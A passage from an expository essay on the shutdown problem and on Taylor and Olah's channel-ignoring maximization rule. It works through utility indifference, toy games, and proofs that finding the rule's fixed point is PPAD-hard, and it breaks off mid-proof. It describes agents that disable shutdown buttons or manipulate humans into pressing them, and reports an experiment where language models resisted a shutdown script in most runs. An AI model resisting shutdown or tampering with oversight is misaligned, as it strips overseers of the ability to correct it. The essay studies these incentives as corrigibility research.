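# How hard it is to compute safety objectives defined as fixed points, and what that means for learning agents

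## What it means to maximize while ignoring a channel

Channel-ignoring maximization is a rule for how an artificial agent should choose its actions. The agent pursues an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, but gives no weight to its influence through one variable, called the channel. The usual example is whether humans press the agent's shutdown button. Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah proposed the rule in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). The idea was Olah's, and Taylor helped make it precise.

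The rule is a fixed-point objective, meaning that the condition for being a solution refers to the solution itself. A policy (a plan for what to do, possibly randomized) is correct if it is the best policy for the circumstances it produces. Finding such a policy amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no fast general method for that exists. Whether this matters for safety depends a good deal on the details of the definition and what it guarantees.

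### The shutdown problem

Suppose an agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a shutdown button. The agent makes no paperclips when it is off. If it can find an easy way to disable the button, it therefore has a reason to do so, even without any fear of death or hostility to humans. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes this point for almost any utility function, a numerical score over outcomes whose average the agent tries to maximize. The paper also lists what a solution would have to achieve: the agent should shut down when the button is pressed, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its goal.

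Rewarding the agent for shutting down works only if the reward is the right size. Suppose the agent expects ten units of utility from making paperclips. If it gets three for obeying the shutdown button, it will sacrifice some paperclips to keep humans from pressing it. If it gets twenty, it will sacrifice paperclips to make them press it, and it might behave badly on purpose to do so. Soares and colleagues proved both results for a simple model with one action before the press and one after.

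Banning particular forms of resistance has a similar problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target and must pass a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. By default, the agent ignores the request. If the designers penalize that, the agent first detours to a switch that turns the requests off. If they instead reward accepting requests, it loops back to trigger requests it would not otherwise have received. Penalizing use of the switch as well works only if someone can list every way of stopping the signal.

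Researchers disagree about how much real systems behave like this. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, all from 2025, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A prompt telling them to comply cut the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that this gives little support to fears of catastrophe, since nothing harmful was at stake in the task and the remaining resistance came largely from one model. That seems a fair reading of the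 experiment. But the formal problem concerns what a competent maximizer would gain from tampering, whether or not present models are such maximizers.

### Utility indifference

The forerunner of Taylor and Olah's rule is a technique from Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined an AI sitting on explosives, with a human holding the detonator in case the AI turned on humanity. A clever enough AI would plan to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed correcting the AI's utility function so that the AI expects to do equally well whether or not the detonating event happens. For worlds in which the event happens, the correction subtracts their average utility and adds the average utility of worlds with the same history in which it does not happen. Up to the moment of the event, the AI then makes the same decisions whatever the event's probability, and has no reason to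 seize the detonator.

Soares and colleagues applied this to the shutdown button and found that it removes the agent's incentive to use resources to change the probability of a press. But the corrected agent plans exactly as if nobody will ever press the button, so it will not use even a trivial amount of resources to make sure that, say, the construction machinery it has programmed would stop on command.

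The other, odder side effect is that the agent arranges for bad outcomes to coincide with a press of its shutdown button, as though that stopped them from happening. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it builds the arm, an unpressed button proves that the coin landed heads, so its expected utility given an unpressed button is 10. The correction term gives it the same 10 when the button is pressed, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. They suggested that using counterfactual reasoning instead of conditional reasoning might fix the problem, but left the details to others.

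### The definition

Taylor and Olah's definition does use counterfactuals. Let $A$ be the agent's action, $B$ the channel, $C$ the outcome and $U(C)$ the utility of that outcome. Let $d$ and $d'$ be two probability distributions over actions. Then define

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\,[U(C)], \quad \text{with } A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

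The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from". Two actions are drawn. The first, $A$, comes from $d$ and only determines the channel. The second, $A'$, comes from $d'$ and produces the outcome, with the channel already fixed. The pseudo-utility of $d'$, written $v_d(d')$, is the utility the agent would expect if the channel were independent of its choice. A distribution $d$ is a solution if no $d'$ has a higher pseudo-utility than $d$ itself, that is, if $d \in \arg\max_{d'} v_d(d')$.

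In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, $do(B)$ means setting the variable $B$ from outside rather than observing it. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) represents this in a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects, by deleting every arrow that points into the variable. An agent that sees someone press the button gets evidence about what the humans noticed and disliked, but it learns nothing about them by supposing that the button was set from outside.

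This removes the agent's incentive to build the mechanical arm. With the button fixed from outside, the coin lands heads half the time whether or not the agent builds the arm, so the arm adds nothing to the agent's pseudo-utility. If building it means giving up anything, the agent won't build it.

In game theory, a pure strategy is a single definite action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other in given circumstances, which here means that no other strategy has a higher pseudo-utility given the channel's distribution. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by changing only their own. A solution in Taylor and Olah's sense is a best response to the channel distribution it generates, which makes it an equilibrium between two copies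 of the same agent.

Armstrong pointed out in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* that two distributions are involved, and suggested choosing the one behind the channel separately, in advance. Taylor and Olah instead require the two distributions to be the same, which makes their objective a fixed point.

They also wanted to cover channels other than buttons. In their opening example, $C$ is the reward signal an AI receives and $B$ is the source code of the program that computes the reward. An agent that ignores its effect through $B$ still tries to earn reward, but has no incentive to rewrite the program.

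### A game with four actions

Taylor and Olah give an example small enough to solve by hand. The agent can shut down immediately; press the shutdown button and then shut down; make 10 paperclips, which leads the humans to press the button; or destroy the button and make 9 paperclips. If the button is not pressed, utility is the number of paperclips. If it is pressed, paperclips add no utility, and utility depends on shutting down: 10 for shutting down immediately, 5 for wasting time by pressing the button first, and 0 for the other two actions.

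Let $p$ be the probability of a press.

| Action | Resulting state of the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed | Pseudo-utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | unpressed | 0 | 10 | $10p$ |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 | $5p$ |
| Make 10 paperclips | pressed | 10 | 0 | $10(1-p)$ |
| Destroy the button, make 9 | unpressed | 9 | 0 | $9(1-p)$ |

No single action is a solution. If the agent always shuts down, the button stays unpressed, so $p = 0$, and making 10 paperclips would have been better given an unpressed button. If it always makes 10 paperclips, the button gets pressed, so $p = 1$, and shutting down would have been better given a pressed button. If it always presses the button itself, it gets 5, but it would have gotten 10 by shutting down at once. If it always destroys the button, it gets 9 but could have gotten 10, because the calculation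 treats the button as unpressed whatever the agent does.

A policy's regret is the size of this shortfall, and a solution has a regret of zero. Regret is easiest to compare across games as a share of the payoff range, which here is 0 to 10. Always shutting down and always making 10 paperclips both have a regret of 100 percent, always pressing the button has 50 percent, and always destroying it has 10 percent.

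We can find a solution by first ruling out the actions that are never best responses. Pressing the button earns $5p$, which is less than the $10p$ for shutting down unless $p = 0$, and at $p = 0$ making 10 paperclips is better. Destroying the button earns $9(1-p)$, which is less than the $10(1-p)$ for making 10 paperclips unless $p = 1$, and at $p = 1$ shutting down is better. That leaves shutting down and making 10 paperclips. Neither is a solution alone, so the agent must mix them. A best response can mix two actions only if they are equally good, so $10p = 10(1-p)$ and $p = 1/2$. Of these two actions, only making 10 paperclips leads to a press, so the unique solution is to make 10 paperclips with probability $1/2$ and shut down with probability $1/2$.

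The pseudo-utility of this policy is 5, but its real utility, which the agent actually obtains, is 0. Whenever the agent makes paperclips, the humans press the button, so the paperclips do not count. Whenever it shuts down, the button has not been pressed, so the shutdown does not count either. The two utilities differ because the pseudo-utility pairs the agent's action with a button state from an independent draw, while in the real game the same action also determines the button state. An ordinary maximizer would destroy the button and get a utility of 9.

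A commenter on the post gave a simpler example of the same gap. The agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the agent scores 1 only if the two differ. The agent can never score in reality, yet tossing a fair coin is a solution, with a pseudo-utility of one half. Both are toy games built to have no pure solution, so their zero scores don't indicate how much performance the rule would sacrifice in practice. They do show that the definition doesn't guarantee any minimum real performance.

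### What the rule guarantees

The guarantee follows from the formula because the distribution of $B$ stays fixed at the one $d$ produces while the agent compares candidates for $d'$. A candidate action's effect on the channel therefore does not change its pseudo-utility, so the agent has no incentive to act on the channel.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) states the idea in causal terms. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if setting that variable independently could give it a different utility from that of its optimal policy. In a diagram with a single decision, this incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility. In Taylor and Olah's calculation, the action under evaluation is $A'$, and no arrow runs from $A'$ to $B$.

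An agent that ignores a channel while maximizing does not necessarily leave it alone. In the solution of the four-action game, the humans press the button half the time because of what the agent did. Farquhar and colleagues state that an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still affect it systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. They regard removing the incentive as enough for safety only where the variable is stable, meaning that unmotivated interference is unlikely to do much harm. A shutdown button behind a locked door is perhaps stable in this sense, but a human overseer's opinion of the agent is less clearly so.

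The property also depends on tampering lowering the agent's utility. Suppose the agent can destroy the button and still make 10 paperclips. Destroying the button then scores $10(1-p)$, the same as making 10 paperclips and leaving the button alone. An agent that always destroys it produces $p = 0$ and gets a pseudo-utility of 10, and no other policy does better when $p = 0$. Always destroying the button is therefore an exact solution. The agent gains nothing by tampering, but the rule gives it no reason to refrain. Hudson notes the same limit for a different construction and concludes that interfering with the shutdown machinery should always lower the agent's utility at least slightly.

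An indifferent agent has no reason to break a working button, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one. Soares and colleagues included repair in what they meant by corrigibility, their word for an agent's willingness to accept correction. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) make a similar criticism of a closely related rule, which Taylor also described in 2016. That rule stops the agent from trying to influence the human's instruction and makes it prepare for being told to stop, but gives it no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

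### Ignoring the evidence as well

A commenter on the post pointed out a further consequence. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button is then pressed if and only if the coin landed heads. Utility is $\alpha$ for a paperclip with the button pressed, $\beta$ for a staple with the button unpressed, and 0 otherwise. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails.

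Because the agent sees something before it acts, the example needs a version of the definition for policies, which Taylor supplied: the current policy fixes the probabilities of the channel, and the agent looks for the policy that does best with the channel set from outside. The button goes down half the time whatever the agent does. Once the calculation sets the button by fiat, the coin no longer carries any information about it. The pseudo-utility of a policy is then

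$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\alpha\, P(\text{paperclip}) + \beta\, P(\text{staple})\big),$$

and if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the only solution is to make paperclips regardless of the coin. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 9$, that policy has a real utility of 5, where the sensible one would get 9.5. Only if $\alpha = \beta$ is the sensible policy a solution, and then so is every other policy.

Another participant thought the rule was working as intended, because the coin matters only through the button, which the agent is supposed to ignore. The reply was that if people are visibly reaching for the button, designers want the agent to start winding down its dangerous projects, still without trying to change what people decide. That seems right about what designers want, but the definition was not built to provide it. The same $do(B)$ that removes the incentive to manage the news also cuts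 the link between the news and the button. According to the commenter, Taylor knew of a version that does react to such warning signs, but it was not reflectively consistent, meaning roughly that an agent using it would prefer to turn itself into a different agent.

### Existence and difficulty

A solution always exists when there are finitely many actions. Taylor derives this from a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 about maps that assign a set of points to each point of an underlying set. The theorem requires the underlying set to be closed, bounded and convex (a convex set contains every point between any two of its members). The map must assign a nonempty convex set to each point and have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of points converges to x, and points chosen from their assigned sets converge to y, then y belongs to the set assigned to x. Under these conditions,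 at least one point belongs to the set that the map assigns to it.

Here the points are distributions over actions, and the map sends each $d$ to the set of best responses to it. A mixture of two distributions is a distribution, and a mixture of two best responses to $d$ is also a best response to $d$, since the pseudo-utility of a mixture is the average of the pseudo-utilities of its parts. Pseudo-utilities change continuously with $d$, which gives the closed graph. Randomization is necessary because without it the underlying set in the four-action game would be four isolated points, none of which is a solution.

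Kakutani's theorem shows that a solution exists but gives no quick way to find it. Taylor notes that a program for finding Nash equilibria could find one, then makes two passing remarks that the later disagreement is largely about. The first is that "in practice it will usually be computationally difficult" to find an optimal distribution. The second is that the definition extends well to approximate optimality, where the agent accepts a policy whose regret is at most a small number $\varepsilon$. In the four-action game, for instance, an agent that shuts down 51 percent of the time and makes 10 paperclips the other 49 percent has missed the exact solution, but its regret is only about one percent of the payoff range.

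## The view that the exact solution is out of reach

Taylor's remark that solutions are computationally difficult to find raises an objection to the whole approach. The rule guarantees that the agent has no incentive to act on the channel only if the agent's policy satisfies the fixed-point condition. If no computer can find such a policy in a reasonable time, the guarantee won't apply to any agent that people can build.

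The argument depends on how hard the search is. Elementary algebra shows that channel-ignoring maximization is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. It is less certain that finding such an equilibrium is intractable, because the known theorems rest on an unproved assumption.

### A game between two copies of the agent

Armstrong restated the rule as a game between two players with the same list of actions. If player one chooses $a'$ and player two chooses $a$, player one gets the expected utility of $a'$ when the channel responds to $a$. Player two's payoff is the same with the roles swapped, which makes the game symmetric. Taylor and Olah's solutions are exactly the game's symmetric Nash equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy.

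Matrices make this easy to check. Let $P$ be the table of channel probabilities, with one column for each action and one row for each value of the channel, and let $U$ be the table of expected utilities, with one row for each action and one column for each value of the channel:

$$P_{ba} = P(B=b \mid do(A=a)), \qquad U_{a'b} = \mathbb{E}\,[U(C) \mid do(A=a'), do(B=b)].$$

Their product $N = UP$ has one row and one column for each action, and its entry $N_{a'a}$ is player one's payoff in Armstrong's game. If we write distributions over actions as columns of numbers, the pseudo-utility from Taylor and Olah's definition is

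$$v_d(d') = d'^{\top} N d.$$

So $d$ is a solution if $d^{\top} N d \ge d'^{\top} N d$ for every $d'$. That is also the condition for $d$ to be a best response to itself in the game with payoff matrix $N$.

Here is $N$ for the four-action game with the shutdown button. Each row is an action under evaluation, and each column is an action that sets the button.

| | Shut down | Press, then shut down | Make 10 | Destroy, make 9 |
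|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shut down** | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Press, then shut down** | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Make 10** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Destroy, make 9** | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Only the entries on the diagonal (0, 5, 0 and 9) can occur in reality, since the agent's own action also sets the button.

Armstrong used this picture to show that the gap between pseudo-utility and real utility has no limit. In his example, the agent can choose left, right or a third action. Left earns $W+1$ if the channel responds to right and $-W$ if it responds to left, with the payoffs reversed for right. The third action earns $-1$ if the channel responds to it, and every other combination earns 0. The only solution is to choose left or right with equal probability. This has a pseudo-utility of one half but a real utility of $-W$, where $W$ can be as large as you like. The third action would have had a real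 utility of $-1$.

The equilibrium has to be symmetric, and a general-purpose program for finding equilibria might return one that isn't. In the four-action game, one copy of the agent can make 10 paperclips while the other shuts down. Each then gets 10 and neither wants to change, but this is no use as a policy for a single agent. A commenter proposed a way around the problem. Let X be the player whose payoffs come from $N$, and let Y be the player who sets the channel. Add a third player, Z, who sees an action taken by either X or Y, with equal probability, and guesses whose it was. Z wants to guess correctly and Y wants Z to be wrong. If Y's strategy differed from X's, Z could guess right more than half the time, and Y would do better by copying X. So in every equilibrium of the three-player game X and Y use the same strategy, and that strategy is a solution. (A similar device appears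 in the theory of reflective oracles, which are idealized machines for agents that reason about each other.)

### Every two-player game is a special case

This shows that a fast method for Nash equilibria would solve channel-ignoring maximization. The objection needs the converse, that channel-ignoring maximization is no easier.

Suppose the channel has one value for each action and reveals the action perfectly. It could be a log entry that names what the agent did. Then $P$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $N = U$. Taylor and Olah's definition puts no restriction on how utility depends on the action and the channel, so $U$ can be any square matrix, and therefore so can $N$. (A button with two states can't produce every matrix, and small channels do turn out to be easier.)

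That covers all symmetric two-player games. To cover the rest, we can use a construction that goes back to David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker's *On Symmetric Games* (1950). Take any game between a row player and a column player, with payoff tables $R$ and $S$. Add a constant to all the payoffs so that they are positive, which doesn't change the equilibria. Then build the matrix

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & R \\ S^{\top} & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

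In the new game, each copy chooses a role (row or column) and a move for that role. If the copies choose different roles, they play the original game; otherwise, they get nothing.

A symmetric equilibrium of this new game must use both roles. If the agent always took the row role, its payoff would be zero, and any column move would do better. The row moves the agent uses must be best responses to its column moves, and vice versa. If we rescale the probabilities of the row moves to add up to one, and do the same for the column moves, we get a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

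The construction takes little computation, and a game with 50 moves for each player becomes a channel-ignoring problem with only 100 actions. A fast general method for channel-ignoring maximization would therefore also give a fast method for every two-player game. This holds even when the agent acts only once and has complete tables of probabilities and utilities.

### Why the search can take so long

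An algorithm is "fast" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube.

The obvious method for finding an equilibrium is to try every set of actions it might use, which is too slow when there are many actions. Each set is quick to check, because once we fix which actions are used, the conditions on their probabilities are linear. (In the four-action game, we got $p = 1/2$ from a single equation once we had ruled out two actions.) But with $n$ actions there are $2^n - 1$ possible sets. For four actions that is 15. For a hundred it is more than $10^{30}$, and a computer that checked a billion sets a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

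In 1964, Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson found a cleverer method, which moves from one candidate to the next along a path that must end at an equilibrium. It often gets there quickly, but in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (2006), Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which the length of the path grows exponentially with the number of actions.

Christos Papadimitriou had already studied what such path-following arguments have in common, in *On the complexity of the parity argument and other inefficient proofs of existence* (1994). The central example is a problem called End-of-the-Line, which involves an enormous collection of points, each labelled with a string of $n$ zeros and ones. The input is two small programs. Given a point's label, the first program computes a proposed next point and the second computes a proposed previous point. An arrow runs from $x$ to $y$ if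 the first program outputs $y$ when given $x$ and the second outputs $x$ when given $y$.

Every point then has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the points form separate lines, closed loops and isolated points. The point labelled with all zeros has an arrow going out and none coming in, so it starts a line. The task is to find any other point where a line starts or ends.

Each point has at most one incoming arrow, and the all-zeros point has none, so a line that starts there and follows the arrows can never return to a point it has visited. Since there are finitely many points, the line must end somewhere.

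This proof is valid but impractical as an algorithm. With labels of 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$ points, and the line may pass through most of them before it ends. The two programs can still be short enough to fit on a few pages. They don't come with a list of all the points and their connections, and the only general way to use them is to run them on one point after another. Studying how the programs work might reveal a shortcut, but no one knows a method that always finds one.

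PPAD is the class of search problems that we can translate into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium is one of them, because we can prove that equilibria exist by following a path like the one in End-of-the-Line.

### The hardness theorems

PPAD includes easy problems, so belonging to it does not make a problem hard. For evidence of hardness, we also need a translation in the other direction, which turns every instance of End-of-the-Line into a game. A problem in PPAD with this property is PPAD-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class.

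Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for games with three or more players in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009). They first turned the lines into a continuous function on a cube, so that any point the function barely moves reveals the end of a line. They then built that function out of games. A player with two actions can represent a number between 0 and 1 as the probability of taking one of them. Payoffs can be chosen so that, in equilibrium, small groups of players add, multiply or compare other players' probabilities. A network of these groups works like a circuit, and an equilibrium of the network contains a solution to the original problem. Finally, they compressed the network into a game with a few players, each choosing on behalf of many players in the network.

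Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2009) that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two-player games, which many researchers had expected to be easier. The construction of Gale, Kuhn and Tucker implies that channel-ignoring maximization is PPAD-complete too.

Chen, Deng and Teng also proved that the problem remains PPAD-complete when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player is allowed a regret of up to $1/n^c$, where $n$ is the number of actions and $c$ is any positive constant. Assuming that PPAD is hard, this hardness at inverse-polynomial precision rules out any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed regret. The earlier proof needed exponentially small errors because it embedded the line in a three-dimensional cube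 with an extremely fine grid. Chen, Deng and Teng used a coarse grid in a space with many dimensions, where each coordinate needs far less accuracy.

The translation into a channel-ignoring problem enlarges errors by at most a polynomial factor, so this result carries over too. With 1,000 actions and $c = 1$, the permitted regret would be 0.1%. This number is only an illustration, because the theorem describes how the difficulty grows and gives no running time for any particular size. The theorem also does not settle the case where the permitted regret stays fixed, say at 1%, as the number of actions grows.

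### How secure the assumption is

Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard. The claim is conditional: if any of the complete problems is hard, they all are.

The assumption is related to P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science. (This P is unrelated to the matrix $P$.) P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the two classes are equal, Nash equilibria are easy to find, because a proposed equilibrium is easy to check. For a channel-ignoring problem, one multiplies $N$ by the proposed distribution $d$ and subtracts $d^{\top}Nd$ from the largest entry of the result, which gives the regret. With 1,000 actions, this takes about a million multiplications, which a modern computer can do in a fraction of a second.

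A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether Nash equilibria are hard to compute, because P could differ from NP even if every problem in PPAD could be solved in polynomial time.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. In 1991, Nimrod Megiddo and Papadimitriou gave a reason to think that finding an equilibrium is not NP-hard. A logical formula has a satisfying assignment if its variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Suppose we could translate any formula into a game and use any equilibrium of that game to tell whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. A formula without one would also become a game with an equilibrium, and that equilibrium would be a short, easily checked proof that no satisfying assignment exists. If every such formula had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have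 short proofs, and most researchers think the two classes differ. Plain equilibrium search is therefore probably easier than the hardest problems in NP, though it may still be far too hard to solve.

P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026. That day, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicted that neither people nor machines would prove P ≠ NP in Fortnow's lifetime. Others are less sure. Anthropic and OpenAI had both just used AI to prove VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson responded by raising an estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 percent. The estimate had been 97 percent until October, when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture.

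AI settled many other questions in theoretical computer science that autumn. OpenAI alone released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in October. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer. The three results Fortnow picked out concern the unique games conjecture, the use of randomness in computations with little memory, and matrix multiplication, and none of the three decides whether PPAD is hard.

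Such a year raises the question of how much to trust an assumption of this kind. Bill Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, reprinted two-year-old notes on the subject in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He argued in them that many people's failure to find a fast algorithm is not mathematical evidence that none exists. He found a more compelling reason to believe P ≠ NP in the fact that a fast algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. A similar argument supports the hardness of PPAD, but it is weaker because PPAD is a much smaller class and its collapse would be less surprising.

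This view also has support from cryptography. Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen showed in 2015 that PPAD is hard if a very strong form of program scrambling is possible. Later work replaced that with more standard assumptions. In *Fiat-Shamir for Repeated Squaring with Applications to PPAD-Hardness and VDFs* (2020), Alex Lombardi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan started by repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a large composite number. Each step is easy, but there seems to be no way to skip ahead without knowing the composite number's factors. The successive results can serve as the points on a line, and short proofs attached to the points show that they belong to it, which prevents false ends. The security of those proofs depends on the hardness of learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations that each contain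 a small random error. A year later, Ruta Jawale, Yael Kalai and colleagues derived the hardness of PPAD without repeated squaring, using only a strong assumption about learning with errors.

Some of this evidence now looks weaker. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems. If factoring is among the affected problems, the squaring argument would fail, because anyone who knows the factors can compute the end of the line directly.

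The argument from learning with errors has held up better. The two companies said their findings do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, and the main standards rely on problems closely related to learning with errors. Anthropic had separately published a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematics behind two of these standards. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the algorithm beats earlier methods only in theory, and that a group of cryptographers estimated that breaking the encryption now in use would take a 302-digit number of operations. A quantum algorithm is also little evidence of what ordinary computers can do, though it might weaken the case that equilibria are hard for quantum computers to compute.

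A polynomial-time algorithm for Nash equilibria would refute the strong assumption about learning with errors, which would be alarming for this branch of cryptography. As of early December 2026, the case that no such algorithm exists still stands, but it has less independent support than it seemed to have a few months earlier.

### From hard problems to real agents

If the assumption is true, it creates a difficulty that economists met before AI safety researchers did. Economists use Nash equilibria to predict what people and firms will do, and Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou argued that these predictions are less credible if the equilibria are intractable to compute. The computer scientist Kamal Jain said that if your laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't find it either.

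A market is a kind of computation, since people and machines follow some procedure that a large enough computer could simulate step by step. If markets always reached equilibrium quickly, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria. The same argument applies even more directly to an artificial agent, which is already a program. It also applies to training, because a training procedure that always produced an exact solution in polynomial time would be a fast algorithm too. The hardness theorems therefore apply to neural networks, however capable they become.

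A proof about the solution therefore may not hold for the agent, because the agent may not find the solution. Simple procedures can miss it even in the four-action game. If an agent starts by shutting down, then repeatedly switches to whatever would have been best given the resulting state of the button, it will alternate forever between shutting down and making 10 paperclips. It will never settle on the equal mixture of the two that solves the game. Better procedures exist for a game this small. But if equilibria are hard to find in general, every fast procedure must fail on some games, and the rule alone does not determine what the agent does in those.

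The usual reply is that a worst case may never come up. A hardness theorem means that no fast algorithm succeeds on every instance, but one may still succeed on all the instances anybody cares about. Fortnow similarly wrote that P ≠ NP could coexist with programs that "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he added that, apart from breaking codes, we would still need P = NP for few practical problems.

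For equilibria, random games support this reply. Suppose we fill in the matrix $N$ with independent random numbers. A single action is a solution if the largest number in its column lies on the diagonal, which has probability $1/n$. The chance that at least one of the $n$ actions qualifies is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n,$$

or about 63 percent when $n$ is large. So most random problems of this kind have a solution without any randomization, and finding it takes one pass through the table. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved a related result for ordinary two-player games in *Nash Equilibria in Random Games* (2007): if the payoffs are random, a simple search through small sets of actions very probably finds an equilibrium quickly.

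But payoffs drawn independently at random are a poor model of a shutdown button. Humans press the button because of what the agent is doing, and a press is supposed to make that activity worthless. This moves the large payoffs off the diagonal, as in the four-action game, where no single action is a solution. Success on random games is therefore weak evidence about oversight, though the search may still be short, since the four-action game takes only a minute to solve by hand.

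Adding a little random noise to every payoff can't, in general, make hard games easy to solve. If the noise changes each payoff by at most $\sigma$, an exact equilibrium of the noisy game has a regret of at most $2\sigma$ in the original one. An algorithm that quickly solved the noisy game would therefore quickly find an equilibrium of the original game with that small a regret, which Chen, Deng and Teng showed is hard when $\sigma$ is inverse-polynomial. The cryptographic results go further and give ways to generate random games that are hard on average.

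However, these hard games all encode long computations, and the theorems give no reason to expect that humans supervising an agent will produce anything like them. It seems more likely that the typical shutdown problem is easy and that a few, which designers can't identify in advance, are hard. A designer who has the tables $U$ and $P$ can let the agent search for as long as is practical, then easily compute the regret of whatever it has found before letting it act. The hardness theorems mean only that, for some problems, this regret may not reach zero in a reasonable time.

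## The view that an approximate solution is enough

No agent that people have built optimizes anything exactly. Training stops when the budget runs out or the results stop improving, and the resulting policy is always a little worse than the best one. Designers who accept this for ordinary goals have no obvious reason to insist on a regret of exactly zero for channel-ignoring maximization. What they need to know is how long it takes to get the regret down to, say, one percent of the payoff range, and what that last percent costs them. (Whether it could cost them the agent's safety is a separate question.)

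This view has some mathematical support, because allowing a small fixed error makes the problem easier in theory. But the known methods that guarantee such an error are still far too slow in practice.

### Two kinds of precision

Chen, Deng and Teng's theorem concerns inverse-polynomial precision, where the permitted regret shrinks as the number of actions $n$ grows. Under constant precision, the permitted regret stays fixed, for example at 1 percent, however many actions there are.

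Constant precision seems a better fit for a trained agent. The payoff matrix $N$ depends on how people will respond to the agent's actions, which designers can only estimate. If every entry is off by up to 1 percent of the payoff range, even an exact solution of the estimated game can have a regret of 2 percent of that range in the real one. Giving the agent more actions doesn't improve the estimates and probably makes them worse, so it would be odd to require more precision from the optimizer as the number of actions grows.

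### The sampling algorithm

In *Playing Large Games Using Simple Strategies* (2003), Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta gave a much faster method for finding approximate equilibria with constant precision. They showed that for every equilibrium there is a simple mixture of actions that does nearly as well, so a computer can find such a mixture by trying all the simple ones.

Their proof is for two players with separate strategies, but it carries over to a single agent that must be a best response to itself. Scale the payoffs in $N$ to lie between 0 and 1, and let $d$ be an exact solution. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that $d$ exists, and the proof doesn't require knowing what it is.

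We draw $k$ actions independently from $d$ and let $x$ be the uniform mixture over the sample, so an action drawn three times gets probability $3/k$.

The payoff of action $i$ against $x$ is $(Nx)_i$. This is an average of $k$ independent draws whose expected value is $(Nd)_i$, the payoff of $i$ against $d$. It works like an opinion poll. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 says that such an average is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. With $n$ actions, the probability that any of the $n$ averages is off by that much is at most

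$$2n\,e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2},$$

which is below 1 as soon as $k > 2\ln(2n)/\varepsilon^2$. So for a $k$ of this size, at least one sample gets all $n$ payoffs right to within $\varepsilon/2$.

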